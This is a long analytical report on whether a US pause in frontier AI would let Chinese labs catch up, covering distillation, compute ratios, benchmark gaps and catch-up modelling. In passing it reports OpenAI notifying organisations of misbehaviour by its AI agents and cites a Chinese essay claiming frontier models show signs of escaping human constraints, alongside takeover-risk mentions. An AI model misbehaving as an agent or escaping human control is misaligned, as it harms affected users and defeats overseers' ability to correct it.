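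Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. OpenAI is one of the companies that Chinese labs are accused of copying, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down distillation.

Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought distillation was "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it, and that K3's size explained many of its gains. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, an unofficial early result put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there may have been no unusual jump to explain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier. Its later training was closer to the frontier, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to distillation. If so, a lab like Moonshot could keep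 improving during a halt by closing much of the pretraining gap with its own chips, then distilling the same American models into a stronger student model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models in the newsletter Interconnects, had taken a similar position some months before K3. Epoch AI cites his view that the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But he also argued that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and that a lab has to build and pay for this itself.

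An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told the news agency that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, and mtslive credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs now use.

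### What would settle it

None of these people can isolate distillation's share of the improvement, because K3 was larger than K2, had a new design, and learned from different data. The rise in benchmark scores reflects all of these changes together. SCSP makes the same point about Chinese progress as a whole. Distillation may not even have a fixed share, because the factors interact. For example, a model gains more from Claude's answers if it is already strong enough to learn from them.

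Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's later model K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Amazon can buy chips far more easily than Moonshot can, so Moonshot must have had some other advantage, possibly distillation. But Moonshot may have the better team, or Amazon may have put less effort into an open model.

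A controlled experiment would take three copies of one pretrained model and train each further with the same amount of compute. One copy would learn from the latest American models, and another only from American models that were a year old. The third would use no American outputs, including American models' judgements of its work. The developer would then compare all three on new problems that none of the models could have seen.

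The gap between the first two versions would measure how much distillation helps, and the third would show how long the stock lasts. If year-old teachers proved nearly as good as new ones, a Chinese lab would lose little in the first year of an American halt. If the third version did little better than the version without American help, the slowdown would come quickly. Repeating the experiment on students of several sizes would show whether stronger students benefit more from the same teacher.

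Moonshot or Alibaba could run this experiment, but neither has much reason to publish the result. Outsiders could run a smaller version with an open model, although the web text it was pretrained on probably includes some writing by American models.

### The Mythos comparison

The nearest thing to a natural experiment began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. Chinese labs could not open thousands of accounts to query it, as they had allegedly done with earlier Claude models. If distillation drives Chinese progress, they should have taken longer to match Mythos than publicly available models.

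K3 arrived a little over three months later, and Mowshowitz judged it to be still solidly behind Mythos Preview. This is weak support for the dependence argument, because K3 also trailed public models by about three months. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot published its weights. A lab held back because it could not distill Mythos might have been at this point in July, but so might a lab that did not need to distill it.

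Anthropic then spoiled the experiment by releasing Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that Fable came out 37 days before K3. That gave Moonshot time to train on Fable's answers, and Mowshowitz suspects that most of K3's Claude data came from Fable. Any Chinese model that has reached the level of Mythos Preview since Fable's release could have been trained on Fable's answers.

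There are other confounders. Mythos may be a larger model than K3, in which case a shortage of chips could explain the delay even if the restriction had no effect. Chinese labs could also keep distilling weaker Claude models while Mythos was unavailable to them. Anthropic argued in its June letter that such distillation helps China approach the abilities of Mythos Preview. Competitors also learned from the announcement alone that such a model was possible.

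K3's uneven abilities also hint that it was distilled from Fable. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a lab that distilled it would get much less help there than with ordinary programming. One security tester found K3 oddly weak at finding software flaws for a model that programs so well, and another commenter suggested Fable's refusals as the reason. But K3 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a different, private security test, and Moonshot may have left security problems out of K3's training on purpose. A better natural experiment would need a frontier model to stay restricted for a year or more while Chinese labs had no public model of the same class to learn from.

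## The case that a pause keeps the American lead in place

Some Americans who want to slow down expect the American lead to survive because they think it comes mainly from chips, and much less from being a few months ahead in research. A Chinese lab can copy an American model's answers but can't copy the data centre it runs on. Many Chinese commentators also expect a slowdown to keep the United States ahead, which is why they distrust the idea.

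### How large the compute advantage is

The fullest version of the American argument is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which the research group Forethought published in October 2026. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and calls this a lead of several years.

Other estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute run from about six to eleven. Lennart Heim put it at roughly ten in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), although a chart in the same article shows 77 percent of compute in the United States and 12 percent in China, or about six to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, traced where chips have ended up since 2022. The China analyst Dan Wang put the ratio at about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

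| Source | Date | US compute relative to China's | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | 10 (text) or 6.4 (chart) | total capacity |
| Astral Codex Ten | November 2025 | 10 | total operations available to each side |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 11 | access to compute if Washington tightens its controls |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 | AI compute |
| Bogaart and colleagues | November 2026 | 7.2 | chips that have landed in each country since 2022 |
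| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 7 | total capacity |

The estimates in the table differ partly because they count different things. For example, counting chips by where they are installed misses capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the two countries aren't close in any of the estimates.

Bogaart and colleagues also report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total capacity grew at that rate, it would reach today's American level in about 2.4 years if it started at a ninth of that level, or 2.1 years if it started at a seventh. "Several years" is therefore a fair but slightly generous description. By then the United States would have more capacity than it does today, unless it had also stopped building data centres.

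Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Horinger is one of China's largest, but it has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The shortfall is in chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. The comparison is better evidence about the largest training runs, which are easier to manage at one site, than about the national totals.

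A halt in training would not by itself change these figures, since chipmaking would continue. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, America's lead in computing power would grow during a pause even as its lead in models shrank.

### What extra compute does for research

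The American compute advantage is much smaller between individual labs, presumably because American chips are spread over more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The ratio depends heavily on which labs one compares. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but China has larger AI companies than those two.

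Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable models. If research speed rises as a power of compute, these two numbers fix the exponent:

exponent = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Doubling a lab's compute would make its research about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its research speed would take almost four times the compute.

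The returns are this poor because research can only partly be done in parallel. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, but it often can't choose the next experiment until the last one has finished. It also tests its most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments are less useful on average. Running more AI researchers helps for a while, but copies of the same model given the same results will often suggest the same next step.

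The exponent is only as accurate as the two rounded estimates behind it, and Parrack gives the 1.9 as a rough figure. An exponent of 0.3 would make the American lab about 1.5 times as fast, and 0.7 would make it about 2.4 times as fast.

Chinese labs may also fall behind more slowly than these speeds imply. If two labs start level and one works 1.9 times as fast, the slower one is about 17 months behind after three years. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. This is a crude check because the compute ratio has not been constant, but it suggests that either 1.9 is too high or Chinese labs have made up much of the difference by following American labs.

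### Spending the advantage on caution

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its own research compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Or it could use twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab, stay about 1.4 times as fast and have over 40 percent of its own left.

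*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a rule of this kind. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would shift compute out of research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent.

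By Parrack's numbers, the rule in their example would use up almost all of the American lab's advantage in research compute. If the Chinese lab kept devoting 64 percent of its compute to research, the American lab would go from having 3.5 times as much research compute to 1.04 times as much. Larsen and Dean's main estimate is for a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, which they think would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway phase of AI improving AI) by about a year. Under that cap the American lab would work about 10 percent more slowly than the Chinese one. Larsen and Dean also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. So American labs could probably slow down moderately on their own without falling behind, but not for long enough or by enough to satisfy the people most worried about AI.

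Parrack's argument is weaker for a full halt, because the ability to do research faster gives a lab no advantage until it restarts. If the United States halted alone for six months and then resumed at 1.9 times the Chinese speed, it would need nearly seven more months to make up the lost ground, not counting anything China gained by copying.

Parrack gives two further reasons to think pacing would do little to shrink the American lead. First, rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. These accidents show that haste has drawbacks, but not that a slower lab would have avoided them or come out ahead. Second, American labs could use the time to protect their models and methods from spies. Parrack calls the American research lead "functionally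 illusory" as long as China could steal most of it overnight, so a pause could only give away whatever part of the lead the labs are able to protect.

### More AI workers

Even if Chinese models matched American ones, the United States could still run many more copies of its own. Heim likened AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. He also compared compute to factory equipment: a company with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it cannot make many of them or try out many new designs. He used this to explain how China could train competitive models with so little compute, since even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models.

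Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, but thought the United States would still be ahead in deployment, which he considered more important. If Wang is right about the current gap, Heim overestimated China's progress, but his argument about deployment doesn't depend on that forecast.

Parrack applies the same reasoning to defence, where nine times as many AI workers could mean several defenders for every Chinese attacker. The ratio could be even higher after research is subtracted. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research, China has 0.5 left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that American research is a single effort. If three American labs each matched China's total research spending, the ratio would fall to 15, which would barely weaken the argument.

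Whether numbers can make up for quality depends on the task. Anthropic lists four fronts on which the two countries compete: model capability, AI adoption at home, global use of their technology, and stability as the economy changes. It considers capability the most important. If China had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before any American lab, it would have had the first system that could find software flaws and chain them together on its own. Nine times as many weaker models might not have found those flaws in time to fix them. But for tasks like customer service or routine programming, having nine times as many workers of nearly the same quality is a large advantage.

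A country also has to put its compute to use. Alexander describes China's strategy as deploying AI faster than the United States, and Anthropic concedes that adopting slightly weaker models more quickly could outweigh their deficit in intelligence. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

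### How the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

If four Chinese labs of the size Parrack has in mind pooled their compute, they would have slightly more than one leading American lab (4 against 3.5), so a merged Chinese project could outpace any single American company, even one running at full speed. But by the square-root rule, four times the compute only doubles the speed, and China would give up three independent attempts to get that doubling. The project's engineers would also have to make different kinds of chips in different places work together. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more energy and more complicated engineering.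 Pooling would not change the American national advantage in running AI, and the United States could respond by letting its own labs cooperate. But if a plan for pacing relies on the 3.5-to-1 advantage between individual labs, its designers should probably specify in advance how American labs would cooperate.

The failure of export controls looks like a bigger danger, because it would reduce the US advantage in both research and deployment. In the Institute for Progress calculation, chip sales cut the national advantage to about twofold. If that happened and the ratio between the leading US and Chinese labs shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 0.8, the Chinese lab would be faster.

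The controls have failed before. Heim lists several failures, including rules in 2022 that let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, which DeepSeek later used, and a leak that gave Chinese firms months to stockpile memory chips before new restrictions took effect. The worst failure was due to carelessness at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, which gave China as much computing power as roughly a million Nvidia H100s. Smuggling gave China far less, since even high estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips.

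China's own chip factories are a slower threat. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes SMIC, the main Chinese alternative to TSMC, as far behind the cutting edge, with more defective chips and worse performance. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built, and the forecasters expect catching up to take many years. But they warn that China could produce much more of its own hardware if American enforcement stays mediocre.

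Washington would have years of warning if Chinese factories were catching up, but it could lift its own controls in a day. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from early December, describes Washington as torn between making deals with China and enforcing the controls properly, and expects a middle course. In *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, Pensalwar (2026) thinks the coming chip controls will not be enough and wants Congress to go further.

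Weak controls would hurt the United States with or without a pause. A pause would make them more dangerous because the country would have given up some of its lead in models and would have only its chips to rely on.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up its own adoption of AI, which Anthropic thinks could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese labs use American chips to catch up to or even overtake the frontier. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the same self-reinforcing cycle.

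Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes a pause, and a pause on research would interrupt the cycle both rely on. But the paper also argues that a close race makes companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. A country could stop for a year and still be ahead with a 24-month lead, but not with a six-month lead. This suggests securing the chips first and then slowing down. People who expect dangerous AI before 2028 may not think there is time for that.

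The last objection is that the United States might fall behind unintentionally. Parrack's numbers suggest that it could then overtake China again by moving compute back from customers to research, and that it would run far more AI in the meantime. This is a reasonable answer if progress is gradual, but the 1.9-fold American advantage assumes that both sides have equally good models. If models do much of the research, the side with the better model works faster, and a Chinese lab whose model made it 1.9 times as productive would cancel out that advantage. The United States would also have to notice in time, which is difficult if China's best models are unreleased. The margin for error is therefore smallest when AI is starting to improve itself, which is the situation that makes people want to slow down.

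### How China reads slowdown proposals

Qi's September article for the Global Times described both sides of the American debate over a pause as protectionist, with Johnson and Bessent trying to stay ahead by refusing to stop and the AI companies by getting others to stop. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". He thought it gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not bought them an overwhelming lead. Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst, did not believe that any company would slow down, saying "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

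Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, blamed zero-sum thinking for splitting the world's AI supply chain when the major economies need to coordinate. In Zhou's view, Americans assume that other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat those countries. Responding to the slowdown debate, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but also called for joint efforts to develop AI for the good of all. Neither ruled out an agreement.

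The Global Times chose experts who agree with each other, but their suspicion has a factual basis. Amodei, who wants tighter chip controls alongside pacing, agrees with his Chinese critics that the American lead would survive. They disagree about whether that is a reason to accept the plan. Ma's prediction that nobody will slow down looks weaker, because two months later Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, although its research continued.

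Some official Chinese writing treats the danger much more seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards the whole subject as an American trick, though it is not a negotiating position. Someone who agrees with it could want a pause and still reject the terms Amodei has in mind.

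Those terms are likely to be the obstacle. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also look like proof to Chinese readers that Ma and Li were right. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of slowing down, while promising American readers that their country would stay in front. That promise makes the same agreement difficult to sell in Beijing.

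Parrack's argument may leave more room for a bargain than any of these proposals. If the lasting American advantage is compute, Washington could accept a cap that let Chinese models catch up and still run several times as much AI as China. Beijing would get equality in model capability, the most closely watched measure. But it would also know that the US had more chips, and would probably ask in return for an end to export controls, which is the concession that would most weaken Parrack's argument.

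## How far behind China is and how long catching up would take

In late 2022, when Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). Chow was writing a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Before the release, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Measurements of K3's lag range from about five weeks to six months, depending on the method.

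### The gap in benchmark scores

The longest record of the gap uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As scaling01 explains, Epoch AI fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Each AI model gets the single ability score that best predicts its results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so American labs gained 20 points in about 14 months.

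SCSP used these scores to compare the best American and Chinese models over time. The first three figures below are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart.

| Date | American lead in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5 at 163, Kimi K3 at 158) | 5 |

The US lead has shrunk a great deal since 2023, but not steadily. It tripled during 2025, and by the end of November Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points while the best Chinese models had about 145.

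Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a point now represents less time. It also found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Even at the faster recent pace, 26 points would take well over 14 months to gain. The 26-point and 14-month figures are compatible, probably because GPT-4 was such a large jump in March 2023 that a Chinese model could be far below it in points and still match what American labs had a year or so earlier.

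Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. In a table that Epoch AI published in spring 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 has 149.9 points, just below GPT-5, which had come out exactly eight months earlier. Thirteen days after GLM-5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The first American model to beat that was Gemini 3 Pro, five months older than K2.6. The Chinese lag therefore fell from eight months to five because of a difference of 1.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. (Epoch AI's own average for open-weight models in early 2026 is four months, so it presumably matches models more generously.)

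Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results come in. While K3's results were still incomplete, scaling01 calculated 155.5 for K3 and used 160 for Fable 5. Both scores are lower than SCSP's, but the gap between the models is again about 5 points.

### Tests by the American and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese open-weight models and tests them on its own servers. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the month before, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of about two months.

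CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's and comes from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability and each task as an exam question with a difficulty:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

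The overall score hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
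| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek did not include in its own report. Two of these, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so a developer can't easily train for them. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The eight-month figure is therefore more credible than the two-month one.

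CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller lag. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both of which were less than three months old. But on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, against 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

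The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a narrowing gap in cybersecurity. It estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The lag was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the American frontier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one exercise, models had to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's browser software into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for about half of the flaws. The institutes called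 these results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. They also covered only cybersecurity, where K3 may be unusually weak (see the earlier discussion of distillation).

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. scaling01 found that K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the ECI, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, or about six months if one compares the two countries' long-run trends. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese labs are strong at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. If both countries' trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but would never do so on the ECI.

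A model can be ahead in one kind of work and far behind in another. Axios reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of how well models build web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. That skill may matter more than most during a pause because it lets a lab run more experiments on the same hardware.

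Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity, serious mathematics or the use of very long documents. American companies select their results too, which is a reason to prefer outside tests for both countries' models.

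Percentages can also mislead because a test can no longer show how far apart two models are once both get nearly everything right. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on both mathematics tests but 39 points behind on the hacking challenges.

Nearly all these estimates compare released models, so they miss progress that labs haven't yet released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs test theirs for longer before release, which could make the true gap about a month longer than the gap between released models. scaling01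 also suspected that American labs were holding back stronger models when K3 came out.

The newest figures, all reported in November 2026, still don't agree. Raschka counted a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Dan Wang estimated six to nine months. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek researchers internally put their own lag at roughly three to six months and thought it could reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

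The nine-month figure is therefore a forecast for a particular case, and it implies that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. A pause might be less severe for Chinese labs than that case, because they could keep querying existing American models unless American companies also blocked them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. New US rules on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that overseas computing power. These accounts, which come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, suggest that the gap between Chinese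 and American models may widen, but they don't measure its size.

In April, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be growing. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly.

### From months behind to months to catch up

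Most of these figures measure how long ago American labs had models as good as China's best model today. For a pause, the more useful figure is how long Chinese labs would need to reach the level at which American labs stopped. The two are equal only if Chinese labs would make that progress as fast as American labs did.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let L be the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's. Let g be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year during the race. If the follower is t years behind, the leader has grown by a factor of g^t since it was at the follower's present level, so L = g^t. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

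lag in years = ln L / ln g

Now the leader halts. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of s each year, and it draws level when it has grown by a factor of L:

time to catch up in years = ln L / ln s

Dividing one formula by the other shows that the time to catch up is the lag multiplied by ln g / ln s. If the follower keeps growing as fast as the leader used to (s = g), the catch-up time equals the lag. If it grows more slowly (s < g), catching up takes longer than the lag.

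Suppose that the growth factor g is 10 and that China is seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average for the lag up to the end of 2025. The leader then has about 3.8 times the follower's effective compute. The table also gives results for lags of four and nine months, and all its growth factors, like the 10 used here, are invented.

| Lag at the start of the halt | L | Catch-up if s = 10 | Catch-up if s = 6 | Catch-up if s = 3 |
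|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 9 months | 5.6 | 9 months | 12 months | 19 months |

The value of s matters about as much as the size of the gap. A follower four months behind that slows to s = 3 needs nearly as long to catch up as one seven months behind that slows only to s = 6.

The value of s depends on the kind of pause. Suppose Chinese labs' compute grows 2.5-fold a year and their methods become four times as efficient each year, so s = 10. If a pause didn't affect their chip supply but slowed efficiency gains to 2.4-fold a year, s would be 6. If efficiency improved only 1.2-fold a year, s would be 3. Under a freeze that holds, s is 1 and the gap never closes. If China secretly broke the freeze and reached s = 1.5, it would need about 40 months to make up a seven-month lag.

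The formula also works for pacing, where the leader slows down instead of stopping. If the leader's growth factor falls to r, the follower catches up in ln L / (ln s − ln r) years. With a seven-month lag, s = 6, and r = 3, catching up takes about 23 months, compared with nine if the leader stops completely. If s is no larger than r, the follower never catches up.

scaling01's forecasts allow a rough comparison with real models. Suppose American labs had halted on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Moonshot's own trend in ECI scores, it would match that model on 23 December, 8.6 months later. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it would take 11 months, with a plausible range of about nine to 14. All of these are longer than the four to five months by which K3 trailed the frontier when it came out. Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the public models used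 to measure K3's lag, which accounts for part of the difference. And because the trends come from a period when Chinese labs could learn from new American models, a real halt might have slowed them further.

The example also helps explain how Chinese labs stay close with much less compute. Epoch AI thinks many of them have about a tenth as much as their American rivals. If both sides used compute equally well and g were 10, the Chinese labs would be a year behind. A seven-month lag would mean that they get about 2.6 times as much out of each operation. That is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, which suggests that a follower might struggle to keep its efficiency advantage after catching up.

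### What the model leaves out

The formula treats s as constant, but s would probably fall during a long halt as Chinese labs ran out of American work to absorb. It could also be much higher or lower depending on whether efficiency would keep improving without large training runs.

The result also depends on how far American labs' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. If the gap is 3.5 months, as it was for Anthropic with Mythos Preview, a seven-month lag behind the public models is a 10.5-month lag behind the unreleased ones. With s = 3, the time to catch up rises from 15 months to 22. This assumes that American labs don't release those models during the halt or lose them to spies.

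The formula is probably too optimistic about the follower when the gap is short. A lab can't improve its best model a little every day, because it has to plan and complete training runs. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method might need about three months to train a model with it. A follower four months behind would have little time for failed experiments if it were to catch up on schedule.

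The formula also assumes smooth growth, but new ideas arrive in jumps. Reasoning models improved efficiency far more than most innovations, and DeepSeek came within about 3 points of the frontier in January 2025 by quickly reproducing the idea. If American labs paused just after such a discovery, Chinese labs could close most of the gap in one step once they worked out the method. If American labs paused just before one, a Chinese lab would have to make the discovery itself. It might spend years without success, or succeed early and overtake the American level in a single training run.

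## What published papers and open models give a follower

Published papers and downloadable models are the public part of the backlog that Chinese labs could work through if American labs stopped. A halt could not take back the copies that people already have, but their usefulness to Chinese labs depends on what the papers and models leave out.

### Papers and announcements

A research paper explains an idea and gives evidence that it works. It seldom includes the training data, the ideas the researchers tried and dropped, or the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. A follower has to redo all of that, but knowing that the method works makes it worth persisting. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it in 1954.

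A follower can sometimes build a similar system from only an outline of the design. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, far outperformed its rivals in the CASP14 contest. DeepMind had described the design only in general terms, but within seven months a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, without knowing the exact architecture or training methods. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold at about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 at about 90 on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. It estimates that the academics used roughly half as much compute, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design. The outline seems to have been enough for the academics to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the unpublished details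 probably account for much of the remaining ten points.

OpenAI's o1 is a closer parallel to a frontier race. DeepSeek matched it with R1 about four months after it was announced, and several other labs also had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, very speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. It has also heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. Measuring from the announcement makes copying look a little faster than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

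Chinese labs have copied one another just as quickly. Nathan Lambert wrote in November 2025, in a passage Willison quoted, that some Chinese labs had started building large models only after DeepSeek's success. He added that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models.

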